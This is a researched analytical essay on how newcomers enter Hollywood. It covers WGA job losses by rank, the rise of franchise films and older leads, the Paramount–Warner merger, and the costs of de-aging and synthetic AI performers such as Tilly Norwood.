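Those percentages, however, are too crude to serve as a benchmark for Hollywood. They cover every country and period in the database, and they include people who never meant to act for a living. They also count unfinished careers as finished ones. The data ended about two weeks into 2016, so nearly everyone who first appeared on screen in late 2015 was recorded as having a one-year career.

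The figure also differs from the third measure in the table. An actor who gets two jobs in one year has a second credit but a one-year career, while an actor who returns after a decade has a long career but no second credit within three years. A proper baseline would cover only American productions and follow each year's newcomers separately, from perhaps 2005 onwards. The data exist, and the calculation is simple.

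Work was spread very unevenly among the performers who continued. The number of people with a given total of jobs fell roughly with the square of that total, so performers with 20 credits were about a quarter as common as those with 10, and performers with 100 were about a hundredth as common. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a rich-get-richer process, in which being cast makes an actor better known and so more likely to be cast again. If they are right, early luck can matter more than acting ability. The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because work also ends up concentrated on a minority in Terviö's model, where the first job reveals who is good and employers then keep those people.

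For careers of at least ten years, the study compared the gaps between working years with the gaps that appeared when the same years were shuffled at random. Performers were more likely than chance to work in a year if they had worked the year before, and spells without work tended to last. The effect of a gap lasted longer for actresses. This matters for the third measure because it suggests that a newcomer whose second job arrives late also has a lower chance of later work. A temporary slump may also do lasting damage to the careers of people who started just before it, though the study did not test that.

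The busiest year of a long career tended to come towards its beginning. The researchers tested whether that year could be predicted, using performers whose careers lasted more than 20 years and who had at least five credits in their best year. They used a simple rule to judge, from only the first part of a career, whether the peak had already passed. The rule adds up every fall in credits from one year to the next, and a total above a certain cut-off suggests that the peak has passed. A performer with 1, 3, 2 and then 5 credits has a total fall of 1, which suggests that the peak is still to come, while one with 2, 6, 3 and then 1 has a total fall of 5, which suggests that it has passed. With the cut-off tuned on part of the data, the rule was right 84% of the time for actors and 86% for actresses. Always guessing that the peak had passed would have been right about 56% of the time for actors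 and 64% for actresses.

That is a good result for such a simple rule, but it doesn't help decide whom to hire for a first job. The test covered only about 1% of the actors and 0.65% of the actresses in the database, all of whom had careers that had already lasted two decades. The rule also predicted how much they would work, not how good they were.

### Where the lost writing jobs were

The figures for writers are more recent and include rank. The WGA counted jobs on aired series in four seasons. In this table, mid-level means co-producer to supervising or consulting producer, and upper-level means co-executive producer to showrunner.

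| Season | Series | Lower-level jobs | Mid-level jobs | Upper-level jobs | All jobs | Lower-level share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 795 | 708 | 1,508 | 3,011 | 26.4% |
| 2019–20 | 345 | 741 | 649 | 1,332 | 2,722 | 27.2% |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 824 | 720 | 1,594 | 3,138 | 26.3% |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 446 | 421 | 952 | 1,819 | 24.5% |

Television lost 1,319 writing jobs, or 42%, between the last two seasons. Senior writers lost the largest number, with 642 fewer jobs at co-executive producer level or above, a fall of 40%.

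Below that level, jobs fell by 44%, from 1,544 to 867. If every rank had shrunk by the same proportion, 895 of those jobs would have been left. So the shift towards senior writers accounts for only about 28 of the 677 jobs that junior and mid-level writers lost. The rest were lost because there was less work for everybody.

TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* gives exact job counts for each level, which produce a tilt of 28. Working back from its rounded percentages gives a slightly different answer. The article reports a senior loss of 642 jobs, or 40%, which implies about 1,605 senior jobs beforehand. Subtracting the senior jobs from the totals leaves 1,533 jobs below co-executive producer in 2022–23 and 856 a year later, for a tilt of 33. Because the 40% is rounded, the tilt could be anything from 24 to 41, but no figure in that range changes the conclusion.

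Grouping lower-level and mid-level writers together hides the fact that the disproportionate job losses fell entirely on lower-level writers, who are closest to entry. Lower-level writers held 446 jobs in 2023–24, compared with the 478 they would have held if all ranks had shrunk at the same rate. Mid-level writers held 421, slightly more than the 417 they would have held.

The loss of 378 lower-level jobs has three parts. The fall from 362 series to 228 would have removed 305 jobs if the number of writers per series and the mix of ranks had stayed the same. Staffs also shrank, from an average of 8.7 jobs per series to 8.0, which removed about 41 more. The remaining 32 were lost because the mix of ranks shifted away from lower-level writers. Calculating the three parts in reverse changes the figures for series, staff size and mix of ranks to 262, 61 and 55, because each step then applies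 to a different starting number. The fall in the number of series accounts for 69% or 81% of the loss, depending on the order used.

The tilt is weak evidence that showrunners had begun to avoid beginners. The lower-level share of 24.5% is the lowest of the four seasons, but if each job's rank were an independent draw, chance alone would produce a difference this large between two seasons roughly one time in six. Smaller staffs also raise the senior share automatically, because every series needs a showrunner however few other writers it has. But in 2019–20 the average staff, at 7.9 jobs per series, was smaller than in 2023–24, and beginners' share was the highest of the four seasons.

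None of these figures measures the share of newcomers. A story editor has usually held a staff job before, and some staff writers have already worked at that level. The union's table combines all three lower-level titles, so it can't be used to work out how many staff writers in 2023–24 were new.

The strikes make 2023–24 a poor guide to normal conditions. By April 2025, when WGA West told members about the losses in *Employment Data Sheds a Light on Contraction's Impact* (2025), the union had found at least 380 lower-level jobs after that season. This count is incomplete and includes writers in development rooms whose shows may never air, so it can't be compared directly with the 446, but it does show that lower-level hiring had continued.

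A later figure suggests that the slump outlasted the strikes. In 2025, 27% fewer members of the union's West branch reported any earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report on the union's data. TheWrap's *Writers' Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of 'Peak TV'* reports that a 148-day strike in 2023 helped cut writers' total earnings by 32%, to $1.29 billion. There was no writers' strike in 2025 to explain that year's low number. But the 27% drop covers film and television writers at every stage of their careers, and anyone who received a single payment counts as employed, so it doesn't show how many of the writers with work are new.

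### Fewer screenwriters for the same number of films

Film writing has declined less than television writing, but in a way that may be worse for newcomers. The WGA counted 198 films released under its contract in 2022 and 197 in 2024. Between the first nine months of 2022 and the same months of 2024, the number of West branch members working as screenwriters fell 15%, from 1,947, while their combined earnings fell only 6%, from $356.9 million to $333.9 million. Average earnings per working screenwriter therefore rose from about $183,000 to $202,000, without adjusting for inflation.

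So there were as many films and nearly as much money, but fewer people sharing it. Studios may have commissioned fewer scripts that they might never produce, which would have given them fewer chances to try new writers without risking a whole production. They may also have given more of the work to writers they already knew. The totals are not detailed enough to distinguish these explanations. Most films also come out well after they are written, so the 2024 releases partly reflect decisions made before the slump.

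Writers' ages show a similar trend. The share of employed screenwriters aged 55 or over rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 21.6% in 2024, according to the WGA's inclusion report, which covers both branches. The report counted 2,445 employed screenwriters in 2020 and 2,149 in 2024, so the number aged 55 or over rose from about 394 to 464, while the number of all others fell by 18%.

Almost all of the decline in working television series writers between 2020–21 and 2023–24 was among people under 55 or of unstated age. Their number fell from about 1,991 to 1,409, or 29%, while the number of writers aged 55 and over fell from about 264 to 255.

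Age is an imperfect guide to experience. Some people start writing late, some of the older group turned 55 after the first count, and the shrinking younger group would include a 54-year-old with 30 years of credits. Still, newcomers are mostly younger, so if fewer were getting in, we would expect the workforce to age as it shrank, and it has. Of the published figures for writers, these give the most reason to suspect a change beyond the general fall in work.

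### Directors and performers

First-time television directors would make a useful comparison, because a single episode is a short trial, like a newcomer's first script. There appears to be no current public count of them. Fuster (2026), in *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, reports that the Directors Guild's 2026 agreement includes measures to boost television jobs and that studio executives will lobby in Washington for a federal tax credit. Both imply that the guild and the studios consider the shortage of work serious, but they don't show how much of it falls on beginners. Lauzen's annual count breaks directors down by sex but doesn't list first-timers separately.

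Less information is public about actors than about the other groups. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, told members he understood how hard it had become to pay their dues and qualify for the union's health plan. Fuster (2026) writes in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* that thousands of members are struggling with one or both as job opportunities decline. Astin added that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch".

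Yearly totals of members who qualify for the plan would be useful evidence about careers that have already begun. Members qualify by doing enough union work, and a newcomer who plays a barista for one day will not come close. If the total fell while first credits held steady, the most likely explanation would be that newcomers were still getting work but then failing to make a living. To distinguish that from fewer newcomers getting work at all, the union would need to publish how many members have any screen earnings, how many are earning for the first time and how many qualify for the plan.

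### Payrolls and filming days

Official employment statistics are the most up-to-date source but the least specific. The American film and sound recording industries lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026, while the whole economy added 57,000 (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*). The loss was a little under 1% of the 409,000 jobs the category had in March 2025. The category combines film with music, and performers and writers are a minority of the people in it. It also includes cinemas, so a chain closing branches could change the total more than television losing all its staff writers.

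Wider job categories are even less useful. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis that found 200,000 fewer creative and media jobs in the United States since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. That fall also began shortly before the strikes and while streamers were retreating from high spending, so its timing alone does not support the headline's claim that AI was the cause.

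Filming activity is a better guide to entry jobs for performers, because each day of shooting requires background actors and people to say the occasional line. FilmLA, which handles filming permits for much of the Los Angeles area, reported that local filming fell 16% in 2025, with a small rebound in the last quarter, according to TheWrap. Some of that work had moved elsewhere, so the Los Angeles figure doesn't measure the change in total production.

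In a report that several Hollywood unions commissioned in 2026, the share of cast and crew on major studios' films who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. The television share fell from 86% to 58%. If the studios' total employment had stayed the same, these shifts abroad would have cut American-based work by about 40% in film and a third in television. The unions want the government to act, so they had reason to choose striking comparisons, but the changes are large.

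Moving a production abroad probably hurts newcomers more than stars. A studio that shoots in Budapest can fly in its leads, but it will usually hire actors in Hungary for small parts such as jurors, waiters and passers-by. A worldwide count from IMDb would include a Hungarian actor with a first line as a new entrant, but miss the Californian who would otherwise have had that line. Any newcomer share meant to describe entry into the American industry therefore has to separate productions by where they were shot.

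## Measuring reliance on established stars and familiar titles

Newcomers who get a first credit still need someone to offer them something bigger, and studios may save their best parts for actors and stories that audiences already know. Four measures would show how far they do this:

- the share of films, and of ticket sales, that comes from sequels, remakes and adaptations
- the typical age of top-billed actors
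- the share of leads played by someone who has never led a film before
- the share of scripts by writers with no earlier feature credit.

Researchers have followed titles and ages for decades. The evidence for the other two measures is mostly indirect.

### Familiar titles take more of the money

The film-data researcher Stephen Follows classified 58,900 features released in the United States between 1974 and 2023 by the source of their scripts. Original scripts accounted for about 60% of films in 1984 and 63% in 2023, but their share of ticket sales fell from 73% to 31%.

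Two narrower counts show a similar shift in the money. *Examining The Franchise Economy*, from the newsletter cprfilm, covers films that played in at least 500 American cinemas at once. *Two Trends Make a Downbeat 2024 Box Office Feel Worse* (tvseriesinzider, 2025) gives figures for sequels alone.

| What counts as familiar | Share of films | Share of US and Canadian ticket sales |
|---|---|---|
| Anything not from an original script (Follows) | 40% in 1984, 37% in 2023 | 27% in 1984, 69% in 2023 |
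| Franchise films among wide releases (cprfilm) | About 20% in 2000, 25% in 2025 | 37% in 2000, 69% in 2025 |
| Sequels only (tvseriesinzider) | Not given | 23% in 2004, 52% in 2024 |

The two 69% figures match by coincidence, because the definitions differ. Follows asks whether the filmmakers had to license an existing work, so a film based on a one-off novel counts as familiar. The newsletter counts that film as original unless it gets a sequel, at which point it is reclassified as part of a franchise. Recent years therefore look more original now than they will once some of their films get sequels. The newsletter's dollar totals also need some caution, because they add up to about $10.3 billion for 2025, whereas Palmeri and Buckley, in *Cinemas exit slow 2025 as ‘Stranger Things’ heads to big screen*, give the research firm Comscore's total as $8.76 billion up to 28 December.

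Counting only the biggest hits makes original films seem to have almost disappeared. Five of the 60 top films from 2016 to 2024 were originals, according to National Research Group and TheWrap's *2026 In the Frame* (2026). The top 20 of 2024 had none. In 2025, the originals *Sinners*, *F1* and *Weapons* made the top 20, according to Newser's *Hollywood's 2025 Comeback Fizzled*.

For a first-time screenwriter, the number of films made matters more than ticket sales. Documentaries, which Follows mostly classes as based on real events, grew from 3.5% of all films in 1984 to 16.8% in 2023. Without them, the share of films with original scripts rose from roughly 63% to 75% over the same period. But median cinema earnings for original wide releases fell from $33 million in 2008–14 to $6 million in 2021–25, by cprfilm's count, so a writer's first produced script is less likely to be a hit that leads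 to a second.

Established writers also write original films. Ryan Coogler wrote *Sinners* and Zach Cregger wrote *Weapons*, and both had written successful films before.

### Leading actors are getting older

The choice of sample matters much less when measuring actors' ages. The Ringer (2022) used IMDb data to calculate the average age of top-billed actors in films released since 1980. It repeated the calculation for films with at least 1,000 user ratings, films with at least 10,000, cinema releases, films that took over $10 million, and each year's biggest hit. In every sample, the average rose from the late thirties at the end of the twentieth century to the mid-forties.

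How quickly actors' average age has risen is less certain. Follows reports in *Do older audiences want to watch older actors?* that the three top-billed actors in cinema releases averaged 37.8 years old in 2000 and 42.4 in 2019. In *How does the average age of actors differ between genres?*, which uses a different sample, Follows found that the average age of lead actors rose from 39.9 to 45.0 in ten years, about twice as fast.

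The latest figures suggest that most older leads are men. Of the 100 top films of 2025, 24 had a white male lead aged 45 or over, six had a man of colour in that age group and four had a woman in that age group, according to Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood Moves from Leading to Falling Behind on Gender Equality*. In 2024, older men led 21 films and older women led eight, according to WIAReport's *Examining Gender Diversity Among Lead Actors in 2024’s Highest-Earning Films*.

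One reason is that stars of the 1990s have kept working. The Ringer took the top two actors from the biggest film of each year of that decade and found that they appeared in 129 films in the 2010s. The equivalent group from the 2000s appeared in only 101, although their biggest hits were more recent. The median age of Americans has also risen by 8.5 years since 1980, and older audiences may like older leads.

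An older lead can also be a first-time lead. In the 2010s, 92 men led their first action film after turning 50, according to Follows's *Is the over-50 action star boom peaking already?* Some, like Tom Hanks, were already famous, and others were stars in India. So the average age of leads could rise even if the share of first-time leads held steady.

That article also looks at who might replace the older stars. Sixty men born in the 1970s had led at least three action films by age 45, compared with 45 men born in the 1980s. Most of the younger group had not yet turned 45 when the data ended in 2025, so the lower count may not indicate a shortage. Among women, 27 born in the 1980s had already led that many, compared with 21 born in the 1970s.

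Stat Significant's *Is Movie Stardom in Decline?* comes closest to a long-run count of new leads. It defines a star as someone with first or second billing in at least three films within five years, each with a budget of $20 million or more in today's money. The number of people reaching that level for the first time has fallen since 2006. This is better evidence than actors' ages, but it tracks people who are already well established, and a studio that makes fewer expensive films will produce fewer stars by this definition, however willing it is to cast newcomers.

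Audience surveys exaggerate the reliance on established stars. National Research Group asks about 3,000 Americans to name up to five actors who would make them want to see a film in a cinema. In the 2025 results, according to LaineyGossip, the top ten were all men born in the 1970s or earlier, and Zendaya was the only person under 30 in the top 25. But people can only name actors they remember, so a newcomer has almost no chance of being named, however good they are.

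### Why studios prefer what audiences know

A few hits make most of the money. S&P Global's *Major studios shave film slate costs by 2.8% to help boost profit* (2026) estimates that the major studios' 97 cinema releases of 2025 will earn $6.23 billion in net profit over their lifetimes, including $1.34 billion from *Zootopia 2* alone. Amazon MGM released eight films, but only one made a substantial profit, and the eight together lost money. Because one hit has to cover the losses on so many other films, executives look for whatever seems most likely to produce a hit.

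A known title or face also makes a film easier to sell. Paramount spent an average of $34.7 million per film on American prints and advertising in 2025, on top of $91.2 million to make it. If audiences already know a character, the studio can spend less of its advertising money introducing them. Media scholar Sean Duncan says in the University of Virginia's *Why Are Movie Reboots So Successful?* that familiarity practically guarantees an audience. Producer Jerry Bruckheimer said in 2022 that studios still gave him the same list of ten men they wanted in a film, according to The Ringer.

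Paramount's results show that established stars and familiar titles don't reliably make a profit. Its two big films of 2025 were the latest *Mission: Impossible*, with Tom Cruise, and a new version of *The Running Man*. They cost $495.5 million to make and took $666.2 million at the box office, of which cinemas keep a large part. The studio's films for the year were on course for a combined loss of $85.5 million. *Terrifier 3* took $89 million on a $2 million budget. It was also a sequel, but a studio could make dozens of films on that budget with unknown actors for the cost of one blockbuster.

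Studios may also overestimate the risk of casting unknown actors. In UCLA IRLE's *UCLA's Hollywood Diversity Report reshapes the industry conversation on representation* (2026), Ana-Christina Ramón, who works on the annual report, says studios worried that casting unknown actors of colour would hurt a film's performance. Her research found it was no riskier than the alternative.

The share of American moviegoers who told National Research Group that they wanted more original films rose from 62% in early 2023 to 72% in August 2025. But when the firm asked moviegoers what they would expect from an "original" film, only 19% chose lesser-known talent. Results from summer 2026 were more encouraging for younger actors. The Ankler reported strong sales for *Obsession*, *Backrooms* and two films featuring Zendaya and Tom Holland, while *Mutiny*, with Jason Statham, opened poorly.

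### The Paramount–Warner merger

The number of studios matters because each one gives a beginner a separate chance to sell a script. Suppose six studios might buy the script and each has a 10% chance of wanting it. The beginner then has a 47% chance of at least one offer. With five studios, that falls to 41%, even if each remaining studio is as likely to want the script as before.

At the end of 2025, Netflix had a deal to buy Warner Bros. and Paramount was trying to stop the deal, according to Luminate's *State of film industry 2026*. Netflix declined to raise its offer, and in February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy all of Warner Bros. Discovery. The WGA opposes the merger, arguing that it will cut output and opportunities for writers. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, has replied that the two studios will release at least 30 films a year, 15 from each.

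That would be a large increase for Paramount, which released eight films in 2025. But the promise covers only the number of films, and would be easy to keep without hiring any new writers. A studio could also make 30 films but commission fewer scripts beyond those it produces, and so try fewer new writers.

The evidence from past mergers is ambiguous. UBC Allard School of Law's *Can a Broader Interpretation of “Genre” Save Movies?* (2025) argues that consolidation reduced the majors' cinema releases from about 110 a year in 1995–2009 to under 85 more recently. S&P Global, which may count a slightly different group of studios, reported an average of 112 new films a year in 2011–19 and 78 in 2025. If that is right, most of the fall came after 2019. Disney bought the Fox film studio that year and the pandemic closed cinemas the next, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

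Stacy Smith, who leads the Annenberg initiative, makes the narrower objection that a merger would harm female actors and actors of colour. Paramount and Warner had the worst records in 2025 for casting them as leads, but one year of Paramount's releases is a very small sample.

### Do franchises shut newcomers out?

Familiar titles may well open leading roles to lesser-known actors, because a studio can save money on the lead if the title sells the tickets. Chris Hemsworth had never starred in a film with a sizeable budget before *Thor* in 2011, and by the following year he met Stat Significant's definition of a star. In Follows's data, superhero films have had the youngest leads of any type of action film in every decade since the 1980s.

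Each of the 20 biggest films of 2024 in American cinemas was a sequel, part of a franchise or an adaptation. Six were animated or, like *Mufasa*, entirely computer-generated. The other 14 had 28 main parts, counting two per film. Only one of those parts went to someone who had never played a leading role in a feature film, and that was Ariana Grande in *Wicked*, who was already one of the best-known singers in the world.

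The share of parts that went to first-time leads depends heavily on what counts as leading a film. Paul Mescal had led the small drama *Aftersun* before he starred in *Gladiator II*. Owen Teague and Freya Allan, the leads of *Kingdom of the Planet of the Apes*, and Joseph Quinn of *A Quiet Place: Day One* had also led only small films. If only wide releases count as earlier experience, at least five of the 28 parts (18%) went to first-time leads, instead of 4%.

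The studios behind the franchise films of 2024 did promote people, but they picked them from television and small films, where others had already tried them out. There were clearer exceptions in 2025. Maia Kealoha, a child with no earlier film credits, played Lilo in Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch*, and the singer Miles Caton made his film debut in a major part in *Sinners*, an original. Parts like Lilo are more likely than most to stay open to newcomers, because each remake of a story about a small child needs a new actor.

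Franchises may do more harm at the next stage, when a newly famous actor needs other films to lead. The journalist Matthew Belloni told The Ringer that Miles Teller would once have gone from *Top Gun: Maverick* to a mid-budget thriller or romantic comedy that tested his appeal, but studios had stopped making such films. According to cprfilm, 60% of original wide releases took in between $15 million and $90 million in the early 2000s, but only 28% did in 2021–25. Andrew Hanssen, one of the two economists who studied the studio-era contracts, told The Ringer that franchise deals may have weakened the incentive to develop actors for anything else.

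A franchise can also keep the same actor for decades. Follows found 20 cases in which an actor started an action series young and was still in it after turning 50. Harrison Ford played Indiana Jones from age 38 to 81.

### De-aging and digital replicas

Ford's last film in that series opens during the Second World War, and the filmmakers digitally altered his face to make him look younger, a technique called *de-aging*. In *The Irishman* (2019), digital de-aging let Robert De Niro, Al Pacino and Joe Pesci, all in their seventies, play men decades younger. For *Here* (2024), the company Metaphysic used generative AI to let Tom Hanks and Robin Wright play a couple from their teens to old age.

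Each of these films gave an established actor scenes that would once have gone to a younger one. De Niro won an Oscar for playing the young Vito Corleone in *The Godfather Part II* (1974), after Marlon Brando had played the character in the first film. River Phoenix played the teenage Indiana Jones in 1989.

De-aging cannot have caused much of the rise in actors' ages, because the rise was well under way before the technology was good enough to use in a leading role. De-aging could still prolong the trend. In the earlier free-agency example, newcomers hold 17% of all jobs. If technology extended successful performers' careers from ten further periods to 15, the newcomers' share would fall to 12%, even though studios would be just as willing to try them.

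Digital replicas can let studios keep casting actors after they die. Peter Cushing died in 1994, but *Rogue One* (2016) brought back his *Star Wars* character by putting a digital version of his face on another actor, Guy Henry. *Alien: Romulus* (2024) recreated the face of Ian Holm, who had died in 2020, for an android of the same model as the one he played in 1979. Both productions still hired living performers to supply the movement or voice, though audiences were not meant to recognise them. Permission and payment depend on contracts and state laws.

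In 2019, producers announced a plan to cast James Dean, who died in 1955, in a Vietnam War drama called *Finding Jack*. This was a proposal, whereas the Cushing and Holm recreations reached cinemas. Dean would have taken a new role that any young actor could have played, while Cushing and Holm returned in parts tied to their own earlier work.

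## Which roles synthetic performers can fill

Recent films have de-aged or recreated real stars. A synthetic performer doesn't copy a real person, so a producer can use one for a part that would otherwise go to an unknown actor. Whether this makes sense depends on how much work a usable performance takes and whether viewers mind.

### How a synthetic performance is made

With the tools available in late 2026, the work usually has five stages:

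1. An artist designs the character by generating dozens of still images, choosing a face and then making pictures of that face from different angles and in different clothes.
2. The artist gives those pictures to a video model with a written description of the shot. The model returns a clip lasting a few seconds, and the pictures help to keep the face the same from one clip to the next.
3. The character gets a voice. Some models generate speech along with the picture. Otherwise the artist generates the line separately, or records a person and converts the recording into the character's voice, and then matches the lips to it.
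4. If a written description gives too little control over the acting, someone performs the scene on camera and software transfers their expressions and gestures to the character. One such tool is Act-Two, which eesel AI's *Runway AI pricing in 2026* (2026) lists as performance capture.
5. An editor picks the best clips, repairs faults, matches the colour and grain to the rest of the film and cuts everything together.

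The fourth stage can create work for an actor the audience never sees. But for a part like a barista, a production can ask anyone in the office to act out the line instead of hiring an actor.

Synthetic performers' main weakness is consistency over a long scene. Runway sells access to its own and other firms' video models, and its price list, *API Pricing & Costs*, includes a Google model that makes clips of three to 15 seconds. With that model, a two-minute conversation needs at least eight clips with the same faces, light and voices, whereas two actors can play it in one take.

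Nobody seems to publish a failure rate for acted scenes, so the best evidence is the effort producers report. PJ Accetturo, who made a television advert for the betting company Kalshi with Google's Veo 3 in 2025, said it took 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips, which works out to 20 to 27 attempts per clip. Newer models probably need fewer, but users still describe the work as slow. TVBEurope's *Particle6 plans first full-length artificial intelligence feature film* reports that Particle6, the company behind Tilly Norwood, spent "months" on test scenes before announcing a feature film.

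### What a one-line part costs

Suppose a café scene needs a barista who has one line and appears in three five-second shots. A day performer's minimum has been $1,283 since July 2026, according to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). The producer also pays 22% into the union's pension and health plans. SAGindie gives September as the start date for that rate.

The synthetic barista example uses Seedance 2.5, the most expensive 1080p model on Runway's list, at 68 cents per second of video. The producer pays for failed attempts too, so the example allows 20 attempts per shot, in line with Accetturo's experience. It also assumes that an artist costs $75 an hour and needs two hours to design the character and four hours per shot to generate, select and repair the clips. These labour figures are guesses, and they affect the total cost more than any price on Runway's list.

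| Cost | Human barista | Synthetic barista |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,283 | $1,050 (14 artist hours) |
| Pension and health | $282 | None |
| 50 design images at 20 cents | None | $10 |
| 60 five-second clips | None | $204 |
| Total | $1,565 | $1,264 |

The synthetic performer saves about $300, but only because the part is small. Each extra shot adds $368 to its cost, while the actor costs the same for the day however many shots there are. At four shots, the synthetic performer costs $1,632, which is more than the actor.

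Cheaper video generation would barely change this. In September 2025 Google cut the price of Veo 3 with sound from 75 cents a second to 40, according to The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half* (2025). Even if generation were free, a synthetic performer would be cheaper only up to four shots. Runway already offers previews at 20 cents a second, and an artist who made all 60 attempts that way and enhanced only the three best would spend about $70 instead of $204. Saving the artist's time would make a much bigger difference, because if each shot took one hour instead of four, the synthetic performer would be cheaper up to nine shots.

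Both totals are incomplete. An actor also needs a costume and lunch, and may earn residuals, which are payments for reuse. Using a synthetic performer requires notifying the union and bargaining with it, and putting the synthetic in the same frame as a human lead takes more of the artist's time. If the crew is already filming the lead in the café, adding a human barista costs little beyond their pay.

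Union pay is lower on cheaper films, which makes the software less attractive there:

| Type of union film | Day rate | With pension and health | Most shots for which the synthetic is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra low budget | $257 | $314 | None |
| Moderate low budget | $449 | $548 | 1 |
| Low budget | $834 | $1,017 | 2 |
| Standard | $1,283 | $1,565 | 3 |

On these assumptions, the small films where beginners often get their first lines have the least to gain from replacing those beginners with synthetic performers. This doesn't hold when the director does the artist's work unpaid, which is common on small films.

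### From crowds to leads

Taking quality into account as well as cost, the roles compare roughly as follows:

| Role | Synthetic compared with a human at scale | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Crowds | Much cheaper for large groups | High |
| Dubbing and off-screen voices | Much cheaper | High, where viewers tolerate the quality |
| Commercials | Often cheaper, if no union terms apply | High |
| One-line parts | Slightly cheaper for up to three shots | Medium |
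| Supporting parts | Usually more expensive | Low |
| Leads | More expensive than an unknown, perhaps cheaper than a star | Low for now |

Filmmakers were replacing extras in crowd scenes long before generative AI. Most of the Colosseum's spectators in *Gladiator* (2000) were digital. Disney's *Prom Pact* (2023) put stiff computer-generated students in the stands among real extras, and viewers mocked them online when a clip circulated that October. Neither film needed today's kind of video model, so these cases are mainly evidence of demand for cheap crowds, not of what AI can do.

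The cost of a digital crowd hardly depends on its size. With pension and health contributions, 26 background actors at $231 a day cost about $7,300 for one day, while a full week of an artist's time at $75 an hour costs $3,000. Union terms cover at most 26 background actors on a television production and 85 on a film, according to *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026), an article from a company that sells payroll software for extras. Productions can fill the rest of a big crowd with non-union extras, who are the easiest to replace because the contract does not protect their jobs. Hochfeld adds that the union will now automatically waive its usual terms for filming large, undirected crowds going about their normal activities, which is another way to fill a frame without AI.

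Stand-ins, who earn at least $270 a day, are at less risk of being replaced. They take an actor's place while the crew sets the lights. A generated image can't do that, so stand-ins lose the work only if the actor is replaced too.

**Dubbing and voice.** Runway charges one cent for two seconds of automatic dubbing, so dubbing a 90-minute film costs $27 per language, excluding human review. In March 2025 Amazon began offering AI-aided dubbing on 12 licensed films and series that had no dubbed version, and human specialists checked the quality. That December it withdrew AI-made English dubs of *Banana Fish* and other Japanese animated series after viewers complained about the flat delivery.

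For the American cinema release of the Swedish film *Watch the Skies* in May 2025, the original cast recorded their lines in English, and Flawless AI's software changed their mouth movements to match. This kept the acting human but left no work for English-speaking voice actors.

From July 2027, American producers will need a performer's consent before using their digital replica to dub them into another language, according to the Association of Talent Agents. This protects the actor whose voice the software copies, but not the dubbing actor, often abroad, who would otherwise have voiced the role.

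Synthetic performers suit commercials because adverts are short, their characters rarely need to return, and their makers can rewrite the script around what the software does well. Accetturo made the Kalshi advert in two or three days for about $2,000, and it aired during the 2025 National Basketball Association finals. Larger brands have been wary of synthetic people. Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advert relied mainly on animals, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its team generated more than 70,000 clips.

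Union terms remove much of the saving. Under the 2025 commercials contract, advertisers can generally use synthetic performers if saving money is not the main reason, but they must still pay into the union's pension and health funds, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). Using a digital replica costs one and a half times the normal session fee, according to SAG-AFTRA. These rules apply only to advertisers who sign the contract.

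There appears to be no public case of an American or British studio giving a synthetic performer a small speaking part, such as a one-line role, in a finished film or series. Such a case would be easy to miss, because few viewers look up who played a minor character. But a company that has signed the union's agreement has to notify the union, which would have strong reason to publicise the case.

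A digital replica is no cheaper than an actor for these parts. If a producer uses a replica that someone else made, such as one the performer already owns, the 2026 agreement requires the producer to pay at least the day rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them.

**Supporting parts.** Hiring an actor at scale for a week costs the producer $5,436, including contributions. On the same assumptions as before, that pays for 14 synthetic shots, or 70 seconds on screen. Most supporting actors provide far more screen time than that in a week. They also have to respond to other performers, so a change to one performance may require new versions of another.

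**Leads.** A synthetic lead on screen for 45 minutes would need 540 five-second shots, costing roughly $199,000. An unknown actor working at union scale for six weeks costs about $33,000, so a studio considering only the cost of one film would cast the unknown. A synthetic lead makes financial sense as a substitute for a star who charges millions, or as a character the studio can own for years. The financial case is also stronger if the whole film is generated, because the producer then saves on sets and crew too.

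In October 2025, Britain's Channel 4 broadcast a documentary about AI and jobs and revealed at the end that its presenter was synthetic. Presenting suits the technology because it mostly involves one person talking to the camera in short pieces. Channel 4's head of news and current affairs said the broadcaster would not make a habit of using synthetic presenters.

### Tilly Norwood

The best-known attempt to create a synthetic star began in July 2025 with *AI Commissioner*, a comedy sketch by the London production company Particle6. All of its characters were AI-generated, including Tilly Norwood. Particle6's founder, the comic actor Eline Van der Velden, told the trade magazine Broadcast International that month that she wanted Tilly to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman.

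Few people noticed until September, when Van der Velden launched Xicoia, a studio for AI characters, at an industry conference in Zurich and said that talent agents were interested in Tilly. SAG-AFTRA responded that the character was "trained on the work of countless professional performers" who had neither agreed nor been paid (Barmack, 2025, *Tilly Norwood*). Emily Blunt called the idea "really, really scary". In Britain, the actor Briony Monroe said she believed that Particle6 had used her image to create the character, which the company denied. The actors' union Equity supported Monroe.

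A company could license every performance it used for training and still put actors out of work. Barmack found that people in the industry were particularly worried about supporting roles, where a convincing synthetic character available at any hour might make replacing humans seem normal.

Van der Velden answered that Tilly is "an AI actor in the AI genre", a kind of entertainment that would exist alongside ordinary film. That is hard to reconcile with the ambition to create the next Scarlett Johansson, who became famous in ordinary film. The defence would be fair if synthetic films attracted new viewers and new money, but nobody can check that yet.

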